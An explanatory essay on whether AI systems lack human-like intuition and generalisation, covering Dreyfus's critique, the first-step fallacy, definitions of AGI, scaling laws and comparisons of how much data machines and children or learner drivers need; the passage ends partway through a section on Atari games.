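# Do AI systems lack human intuition and generalisation, and what would that mean for timelines to human-level AI?

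## What does the claim say?

A teenager can learn to drive in a few weeks of lessons and then drive a different car through a town they have never visited. Driverless car companies train their software on far more driving than anyone does in a lifetime before they trust it on the same roads.

The contrast is often used in debates about how soon artificial intelligence will match people. Yann LeCun, in *Learning From Observation*, concluded from it that researchers are "missing something big". LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. He used the example again at a summit in India in February 2026 (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). The comparison is imperfect, because the teenager brings a childhood of seeing and moving to the first lesson. Still, many researchers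 believe it reflects a real difference. They think people learn from little experience and apply what they learn across sizes, settings and subjects, while AI systems do well only on tasks close to those they were trained on. If that is right, and if further progress depends on the human ability, then human-level AI (AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work) may have to wait for a new idea as well as more computing power.

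### Generalisation and related terms

Generalisation means doing well on cases the learner did not train on. A child who has practised adding two-digit numbers and gets a new two-digit sum right has generalised a little. A ten-digit sum, or a word problem about apples and change, differs in kind from the practice sums. Researchers call such cases "out-of-distribution", where the distribution is the pool of cases the training examples came from. Most of the dispute about AI systems concerns these harder cases.

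An AI system can do many things without being able to generalise. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari video games but could not play a 58th that it had never practised.

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Someone who can pick out an unfamiliar fruit after seeing it once is more sample-efficient at that task than a program that needs a thousand photographs. Transfer is a gain in one skill that comes from learning another, as when a knowledge of Latin speeds up Italian. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this into a test. Take two copies of the same learner, let one of them practise on some earlier tasks, and give both a set of fresh tasks:

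average score with practice − average score without practice ≥ θ, where θ is a fixed amount above zero.

If the inequality holds, the practice has transferred. But Majumdar draws the fresh tasks from the same pool as the practice tasks, so a system could pass this test even if its practice doesn't transfer to other kinds of task.

Intuition is fast judgement that comes from experience and involves no explicit reasoning. A strong chess player uses it to see at a glance that a position is lost. Intuition can fail to generalise, since the same player's quick judgement might be worthless if the rules were changed.

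Two more terms describe how ability at one task relates to ability at others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones: someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at puzzles. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without reference to this work. Jaggedness is the uneven profile of a system that is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find similar or easier. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave an example in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model that does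 well on hard tests may introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second.

### Three meanings of "scale"

People who make this claim sometimes say that machines lack "scale-based intuition". This is not a settled technical term, and "scale" can mean at least three things here.

Scale can mean the amount of data and computing power that goes into training a system. Intuition based on scale would then be judgement gained from a vast number of examples, which machines plainly have. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that in chess and Go programs a neural network scores every possible move and the program explores only the moves with the best scores. The scoring is fast, comes from experience, and involves no explicit reasoning.

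"Scale" can also mean the size or length of the problem. A person who can pack a suitcase has some idea of how to load a van, and a person who can plan an afternoon has a start on planning a month. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports a scheme by Felicia and colleagues that sorts spatial tasks into centimetre, metre and kilometre sizes. Felicia and colleagues argue that a mismatch of size is a primary reason skills fail to transfer in spatial AI, but this is a position, not a measurement. Lassiter and Bent give the example of an agent trained in surgical stitching that fails at urban planning. The example is weak because a surgeon with no training in planning would fail too. A fair comparison would test AI systems on changes of size that people can handle.

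Lastly, "scale" can mean the level of detail, in which case the ability in question is moving between the parts and the whole. LeCun's example is the gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignores the position of every molecule. Similarly, nobody uses quantum physics to explain a conversation, though it is possible in principle. LeCun thinks that choosing what to leave out is at the root of intelligence. He argues that systems that must predict every detail of their input are poorly suited to learning how to make that choice, though he concedes that this is much less of a problem for text than for video.

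The dispute, then, is over changes in the size of a problem, over changes in the level of detail, and over generalisation at large.

### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word at each point. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The loss measures the model's error, and is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words that appeared.

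Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it according to the score it receives. Sutskever tells Patel that, in the usual method, the model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, a grader scores the solution, and the algorithm uses that score to train the model on every step. If a program passes its tests, the model becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to it.

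Sutskever observes that developers don't need to choose pre-training data carefully because they want all of it. For RL they have to decide which tasks to set, and he suspects that many of them base those tasks on the public tests they want to do well on. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours, also does well, and is likely to have the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first student. The analogy illustrates the suspected gap but isn't evidence that it exists.

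A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can still learn from the material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user can paste in the vocabulary of an invented language and get a passable translation, but a later conversation starts without that vocabulary unless somebody supplies it again. Continual learning would be lasting improvement from experience after deployment, like that of a new employee who is more useful in the sixth month than in the first.

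The case for expecting steady progress rests partly on scaling laws. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to past training runs, that relates the resources put into training to the loss that comes out. In its simplest form

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the computing power, and a and b are constants. Every doubling of C multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−b). If b were 0.05, to take a round figure, one doubling would cut the loss by about 3.4 per cent and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, by about 29 per cent. Progress of this kind is dependable and expensive.

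Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that such laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and that the computing power used for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. (Language models wrote most of this review, done for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers directed and checked their work.) The researchers also cite an estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032 developers will have used up the good public text written by people. More important here, they call the relation between loss and general intelligence unclear. The equation has no term for cases that differ in kind from the training text. A smooth fall in loss is therefore equally consistent with the view that models are learning something general and the view that they are learning more and more separate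 cases.

### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the claim runs as follows.

1. People have a general ability to generalise.
2. Current AI systems lack it.
3. Further gains towards human-level AI require it.
4. So human-level AI is further off than present trends suggest.

Each of these can be false while the others stand.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, deny that people have general intelligence at all. They argue that people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival and cannot see the gaps in their own abilities. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, who loses to ordinary software. They say he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have replied that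 this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these. Majumdar reaches a related formal result, that whether a system counts as general always depends on the set of tasks, because one can choose tasks that expose any weakness it has.

These objections damage the claim's wording more than its substance. The argument requires only that people can learn new kinds of human work from modest experience, not that they can be good at everything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people adapt remarkably well within their range, and that range seems to extend beyond what evolution prepared people for. According to CTech's account of his interview, Sutskever says that people are more sample-efficient and more robust than models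 even at coding, which is too recent for evolution to have shaped. Even if Goldfeder and colleagues were wholly right, machines could still lack any general ability and need one to make up for the specialities that evolution gave people. The argument would only lose people as proof that such an ability can exist.

Sutskever thinks current systems lack this ability, and says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that predicting the next word demands so much knowledge of the world that even early language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, and he thinks this already made them general. If he is right, human-level AI may well require generalisation, but the requirement is no obstacle. Joscha Bach, another researcher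 Musser interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. The two are partly addressing different questions, since Agüera y Arcas looks at how much a model can do and Bach looks at how much it had to read before it could do it.

The claim assumes that human-level AI needs this ability, which is false if broad training can substitute for it. Developers might train models on so many kinds of work that few tasks in the economy remain out-of-distribution. Such a model would be like a student who had practised every subject for 10,000 hours. François Chollet, who created a well-known series of tests of learning on unfamiliar puzzles, accepts this possibility in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He writes that a system with unlimited experience can show high skill at any number of tasks and have almost no power to generalise. LeCun doubts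 that the approach is practical. He tells Manyika that however many questions developers cover, a long tail of others remains, and on those a model that seemed brilliant suddenly looks foolish. Whether broad training is enough therefore depends a good deal on how many unusual cases real work contains and how much the unforeseen ones matter.

Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion about timing also depends on the premise that the missing ability will take longer to arrive than the trends imply. It might emerge from more training of the present kind, or someone might find the new idea next year. The trends also reflect changes in method as well as growth in computing power. One such trend is in the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two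 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over the same years developers moved from enlarging pre-training to enlarging RL, so the trend already includes at least one large change of method. Extending the trend assumes that further changes will come at about the same rate, and a sceptic has to explain why the next one will take longer.

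### What counts as human-level

The argument's strength depends heavily on how people define its target, which many call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions in use by whether they require AI that can do tasks or AI that can learn to do them.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do: it must have at least the breadth and depth of mental skill of a well-educated adult. They measure this with the kinds of test batteries psychologists use on people. On their scale GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 per cent and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57 per cent, with uneven results across skills and a severe weakness in long-term memory. Surveys of experts use another definition based on what systems can do, high-level machine intelligence, but the term has had two meanings. In one,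 machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the other, which Aguilera Briones (2026) quotes from a large survey in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These standards are so different that a forecast for one cannot be used for the other.

Chollet gives the main definition of intelligence in terms of learning. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. He treats skill as only the output of that process. On a matching definition, human-level AI would be a system that can learn any task as efficiently as a person can.

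If human-level AI means AI that learns as efficiently as people do, then the third step of the argument, that human-level AI requires this efficiency, is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. But the conclusion then concerns only the date at which machines learn as efficiently as people. A machine that needed an enormous amount of training for each job could do every existing job well, and put people out of work, without being human-level in this sense. If human-level AI is instead defined by what it can do, the third step is a factual claim about what it takes to perform well across human work, and it could be false. The argument goes wrong when someone defends the step using one definition and then applies the conclusion to a forecast that used the other.

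Aguilera Briones shows how much the choice of definition can matter. The author used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under competing families of definition, the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on performance supported the claim; those based on learning efficiency did not. The author alone selected and scored the definitions, and calls for independent repetition in the preprint, but the split is easy to explain because the definitions measure different quantities.

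Some definitions are based on what an AI system can do but include the disputed ability among the tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe one, common among forecasters who expect rapid progress, that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. "Nearly all cognitive work" is a slightly less strict standard, because a system with poor sample efficiency could meet it if its training had been broad enough and the work did not change too fast.

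## Is intuition the thing that machines lack?

The oldest detailed version of the claim is that machines lack intuition. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued this in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND. At the time, the best-known AI programs followed explicit rules written by programmers. Dreyfus thought that skilled people do not work by following rules, and that a program that does cannot match them.

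### Dreyfus's argument from chess

A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves and the opponent about as many replies, so the number of possible continuations multiplies with every turn. No program can follow them all. Programmers therefore wrote heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which moves to ignore. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, believed that chess masters used heuristics too, and that researchers could discover them by recording players thinking aloud.

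Dreyfus examined one of these records, in which the player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended and only then works through what might follow if he advances a pawn. Dreyfus called the first activity "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Simon himself estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders.

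Dreyfus argued against the idea that the player had done the checking unconsciously. If unconscious checking is fast and accurate, it is odd that the player gives it up for slow, conscious checking just when he has found something. If it is poor, doing the same thing consciously should not help much. He concluded that zeroing in is a different kind of process, in which a vague awareness of the whole board makes some parts look promising or dangerous.

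Dreyfus also argued that rules could not reproduce this process. Suppose a programmer wants to define when a chess piece is in danger. That depends on what defends the piece, whether capturing it would expose a check, and which side is attacking, among other things. Defining those things exactly eventually requires saying which pieces are in danger, so the definition is circular. A crude definition avoids this, but then the program plays crudely. Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem because they make the idea of danger only as precise as the decision in front of them requires.

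On this basis he sorted intelligent activity into four areas. He expected digital computers to do well at two of them, rote association and formal problems small enough to calculate, such as noughts and crosses. He thought the everyday use of language was beyond computers. He put chess and Go in the remaining area, formal problems too large to calculate, where he expected computers to make little progress. According to his table, these games require "global intuition and detailed counting out".

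Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later developed this into a general account of how people acquire skill, best known from their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). The account has five stages, which a learner driver might go through as follows.

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a set speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues picked up from examples, such as the sound of the engine.
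3. A competent driver chooses a plan, attends to the cues that matter for it, and starts to feel responsible for how things turn out.
4. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for the bend, then works out whether to brake.
5. An expert slows down without deciding to.

On this account, a rule-following program is a very fast novice. The weak point is that the account infers how skill works from how it feels. An expert's brain may compute something even if the expert cannot state a rule, and a machine might compute it too. Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, complained of this kind of mistake in a hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, saying that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. The complaint seems fair against the argument about danger, which at most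 rules out one way of writing a chess program. But Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day. The chess program that Simon had built with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, for example, lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus also criticised AI forecasting. The editors of an early collection of AI papers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon.

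He found a real case in the work of Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had reviewed research on machine translation. In the 1950s researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that replaced one word at a time, and many of them felt that a working translator was close. Bar-Hillel pointed out that they had solved many problems, but the simplest ones, and that the few left were very hard. Bar-Hillel later coined "first-step fallacy" for the belief that an early success means a project is on course to reach its goal.

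In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the idea to modern AI. She describes four mistakes that lead to overconfident forecasts. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises this as the belief that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards AI that works in every domain. Mitchell's examples include Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that commentators hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which drew similar descriptions.

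Her second mistake is to assume that whatever people find easy is easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at draughts than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement have evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. People notice the effort of reasoning but overlook what perception and movement involve. If he is right, a machine's success at something people find hard is poor evidence that it will soon do what they find easy.

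The paradox does not determine which tasks will stay hard, though. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, but language models now do it fluently. She listed translation among the relatively easy things, although machine translation had earlier disappointed Bar-Hillel.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Mitchell that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. He also suggested that, by Moravec's paradox, mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go did. One objection is that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, whereas mathematics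 has no such limits. But AI has since contributed to new results in mathematics, which supports Ngo's suggestion.

Another critique, the forum post *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, argued that even narrow successes carry over a little, since DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, its Go program, to MuZero, which learned many games. The researchers' method carried over, but they still trained a separate network for each game. GPT-3 is a stronger example because a single network with fixed parameters handled many different tasks.

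The first-step fallacy is therefore the mistake of inferring from success at one task that a general ability is near. Such success does not show that the ability is far off either. A forecaster has to ask whether the trained system's skill, the method, or only the researchers' confidence carried over.

Mitchell now puts more weight on measurement. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast episode from August, presents her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that processes information in non-human ways, and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, and offers six principles for better tests. As a warning, she cites a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to small, unintended movements by its questioners. Her 2021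 paper describes a similar problem in neural networks, which often learn a statistical shortcut that gives correct answers on the training examples and wrong ones elsewhere. If machine intelligence is alien in this sense, a forecaster cannot infer its general ability from a test score as one might for a person.

### Machines with intuition but little deliberation

Many researchers reached the opposite conclusion from Dreyfus. A neural network learns from examples rather than explicit rules, and it produces an answer in one quick pass. By that description it has intuition but lacks the slow, step-by-step thinking that early AI programs were built to do. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng offered the rule of thumb that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell quotes this as an example of underestimating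 how complex unconscious thought is, but it is also a fair summary of what neural networks had turned out to be good at.

AlphaGo is the clearest case. Go has far more legal moves in a typical position than chess, and programs that relied on search had never matched the best players. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, who described AlphaGo in 2016, first trained a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. It was trained to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players, and it picked that move 57 per cent of the time. They then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. Without any search, the improved network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that used search.

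The full system added search, and the network's first impressions guided it. At each point the program favoured the move with the highest total of two quantities: how well the move had done in the search so far, and a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability the policy network gave the move before any search and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. Suppose one move has a P of 0.40 and another 0.01. The first starts with a bonus forty times as large, and the search would have to try it 39 times before its bonus fell to the level of the untried second move. A move that looked bad at first glance could still win through, but it had to wait. A second network judged how good the resulting positions were. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

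The policy network's initial judgements are a clear case of intuition. The whole program fits the method in Dreyfus's table rather closely, since the policy network does the zeroing in and the search does the counting out.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, gave the best-known version of the opposite diagnosis in a 2019 lecture. He used two terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had popularised. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, like recognising a face, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, like multiplying 17 by 24. Bengio said that neural networks were good at System 1 tasks and needed new methods for System 2. He also connected System 2 with out-of-distribution generalisation, because deliberate thought lets people combine what they already know to handle a situation they have never met. For example, a driver in a country with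 unfamiliar traffic rules has to work out what to do instead of relying on habit. On this view, machines generalise badly because they have intuition but little ability to deliberate.

In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave OpenAI's language models puzzles that tempt people into an intuitive but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that springs to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Up to the later versions of GPT-3, larger models gave the tempting wrong answer more often, much as people do. The ChatGPT models that followed mostly answered correctly, often by writing out their working first. These models still did well when the researchers stopped them from writing out their working.

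The newer models' quick answers had improved, so their success did not depend on deliberation. They may have had more practice on puzzles of this type. The researchers wrote new versions of the puzzles, so the models could not have recalled the answers, but they may have been familiar with the trick.

These experiments are now out of date, because developers have since begun training models to deliberate. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of working, try different approaches and correct its own mistakes before answering. The company reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a demanding American school mathematics competition with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, its earlier general model. o1 still predicted one fragment of text at a time,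 but it could build on the working it had already written, so many quick judgements combined into slower reasoning.

Given this, the claim that machines simply lack deliberation is hard to defend. Mitchell doubts that they deliberate as people do, but that is a separate question. Bengio's further suggestion that deliberation would improve generalisation has less support. The model that swaps one bug for another in Sutskever's story dates from late 2025, when leading models could already reason at length. One anecdote can't settle the question, but it suggests that adding deliberation did not remove the kind of failure that worries him.

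### What survives of Dreyfus's argument

By 1988 neural networks were back in favour, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, acknowledged that the argument against rules did not apply to them. A network can learn a skill without anyone having a theory of that skill. They thought that success with networks would support their view of human expertise, but they doubted that success would come easily because they saw another problem in how networks generalise.

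Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, since each number doubles the last. But 14 also fits, because the gaps would then be 2, 4 and 6. A network that answers 14 has generalised well, but not as people would. Designers can rule out unwanted generalisations in advance, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that the good sense is then the designer's, and that it works only in the contexts the designer had in mind. They suggested that a network might need a structure like the brain's to share people's sense of what is reasonable. To learn from its own experience, it might also need human needs and emotions, and a body that can be hurt.

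A weaker form of the argument about relevance still holds. Language models have learned much of the human sense of what is relevant without living a human life. They learned it from text, which shows what people considered worth mentioning and which conclusions they found natural. Dreyfus and Dreyfus did not foresee this. But text is a guide to relevance mainly in the sorts of situation that people have written about. In a truly new situation, a person can use their needs and purposes to decide what matters, and it is less clear what a model can use.

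A body seems unlikely to be a general requirement, given how much abstract work models do without one. Ngo made a similar point against Mitchell, who lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as a fourth mistake. He noted that some AI systems already combine images with words, and that programs trained by reinforcement learning already perceive and act. A body could still matter as a source of unusually informative data. A commenter on the *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* suggested that it lets a learner run experiments, such as pushing a block one way, then another, and comparing the results. A robot of any shape could do this, and a good enough simulation might too.

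The Dreyfus brothers believed that learners begin to care about the outcome at the third of the five stages, and that those who stay detached never become experts. AlphaGo is a counterexample if caring means having feelings, as there is no good reason to think it minded losing. But its training algorithm did use a score that showed which games had gone well. Much human work has no such score. A manager who has taken on a difficult project may wait years to learn whether it was a good decision, and has to judge along the way how it is going. People seem to rely on what they care about to make these judgements. Developers of AI systems have to supply some substitute, which is easier for games and mathematics than for management.

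### Failed predictions on both sides

Dreyfus and Mitchell both collected optimistic predictions that failed. Pessimists have a record too, and some of the entries are Dreyfus's own.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | They could not in 1980 |
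| Marvin Minsky, 1960s: researchers will substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation | They did not |
| Anthony Oettinger, 1963: for the foreseeable future, machines will read only print with a very uniform layout | Ordinary phones now read varied print and handwriting |
| Dreyfus, 1965: significant progress at games like chess and Go must wait for an entirely different sort of computer | Digital computers beat Kasparov in 1997 and Lee Sedol in 2016 |
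| Dreyfus, 1967: a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong | A DeepMind robot arm won 13 of its 29 matches against human players in 2024 |

Dreyfus was wrong about chess and Go in different ways. Counting out took chess programs much further than he expected. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and had little that resembled a master's intuitive sense of the board. Go programs did need something like zeroing in, as he had said, but an ordinary digital computer could learn it. He had assumed that a machine that works in exact, separate steps could only handle a problem by breaking it into such steps too. But a computer can use those steps to simulate a neural network, whose judgements need not correspond to any rule a person could write down.

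The optimists were also wrong about games. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue was such a machine, and it could only play chess. AlphaGo had intuition, but its skill was just as narrow.

Simon and Dreyfus both assumed that a machine would need human abilities to play chess well. Simon expected a successful chess program to have those abilities, while Dreyfus expected programs to fail because they lacked them. The claim about timelines rests on a broader version of the same assumption, that human-level AI requires human-like generalisation. Chess and Go show that the assumption can be wrong, but they are unusually favourable cases for machines because they have fixed rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as the computer has time to play.

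## How much more experience do machines need than people?

Computers can play practice games quickly and cheaply. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. In most other work, experience is slower or more expensive to collect, so the amount a learner needs matters more. Machines need vastly more experience than people to learn language, but on many Atari games that gap has closed. For driving, the gap is hard to measure.

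### Words

Estimates of how much language children hear vary, partly because families differ so much. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects estimates ranging from 6 million to 60 million words for the first five years. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives an upper limit of about ten million words a year.

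DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, reports that it pre-trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Four tokens make roughly three English words, so this is about 25 trillion words. That is about 250,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard, using the high estimate of 100 million words. Five-year-olds already speak fluently, and on the estimates above the model was trained on between 400,000 and 4 million times as many words as they have heard. Warstadt and colleagues gave a ratio of only 1,000 to 10,000 because they were considering models trained on less text.

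These ratios overstate the difference in sample efficiency, because the model also learned far more than a child does. V4-Pro learned more about law, medicine and programming than any 13-year-old knows. A fairer test would train a model on only as much text as a child encounters and measure its performance.

### Models trained on a child's ration of text

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The organisers supply a collection of text that includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's books. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

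*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best models scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and pooling the judgements of 20 people gives 96 per cent. According to Warstadt and colleagues, the 2023 winner beat Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, on the competition's own tests. So a model does not need trillions of words to learn most ordinary grammar.

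The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of these constructions. Models did little better than chance at turning statements into questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Yet Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard around 50 million words. The models also go through their text several times, and ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of input. The organisers defended repetition by saying that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that this is a large and unjustified assumption about how the mind works.

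Making the training text more like what a child hears has not reliably helped. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Many entrants tried presenting easy sentences first, mostly without success. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of this size also have trouble with in-context learning. Children who have heard this much language, by contrast, can pick up a new word very quickly.

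Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured how that speed develops. He used parents' repeated reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

t^κ

where t is the child's age and κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ were 1, an hour of listening would be worth the same at any age. Frank's estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3. Going from 20 months to 22 months raises t by 10 per cent. With a κ of 1, that would raise the odds by 10 per cent as well, but with a κ of 10.6 it multiplies them by about 2.7. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

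Frank then trained GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and its κ stayed close to 1. He suggests that children speed up partly because their memory and processing mature, and partly because they use the language they know to work out what new words mean. The parents reported only words their children said, so some of the acceleration may come from learning to speak clearly. The result also covers only small models trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how fast a large model that is already trained can learn a word.

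Commercial developers also care about this because they are running short of new text. The simplest remedy is to reuse old text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over the same data work almost as well as fresh data, after which the benefit falls quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a way to go further, using larger models, heavy regularisation (penalties that discourage a model from memorising its examples) and the combined predictions of several separately trained models. The researchers estimate that this could match their standard method with 5.17 times less data. They tested it with 200 million tokens, and their scaling laws predict that the reduction would persist with more. If it did, the ratio of 250,000 would fall to about 48,000, which would be useful to developers but would close very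 little of the gap with children.

### Driving

Britain's driving-test agency says the average learner takes 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of practice. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, the year it opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is around 670,000 hours, or about 10,000 times the learner's 67 hours. Waymo had also driven more than ten billion miles in simulation.

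But the two figures measure different things. Waymo's engineers used much of that driving to test the software, and they wanted it to be much safer than a teenager who has just passed the test. The learner's childhood also matters, since a 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. If all of that counts as preparation for driving, Waymo's road experience was only about seven times as long. Counting all of it understates the gap, because most of childhood has little to do with traffic, but some of it is relevant. The gap could therefore be anywhere from small to huge, depending on how much of childhood is counted.

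### Atari games

Games give a cleaner measurement, because a person and a program can play the same game for the same number of hours. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN played each game for the equivalent of 38 days, about 460 times as long as the roughly two hours of practice given to the professional games tester it was compared with. It still reached three-quarters of the tester's score on only 29 of the games.

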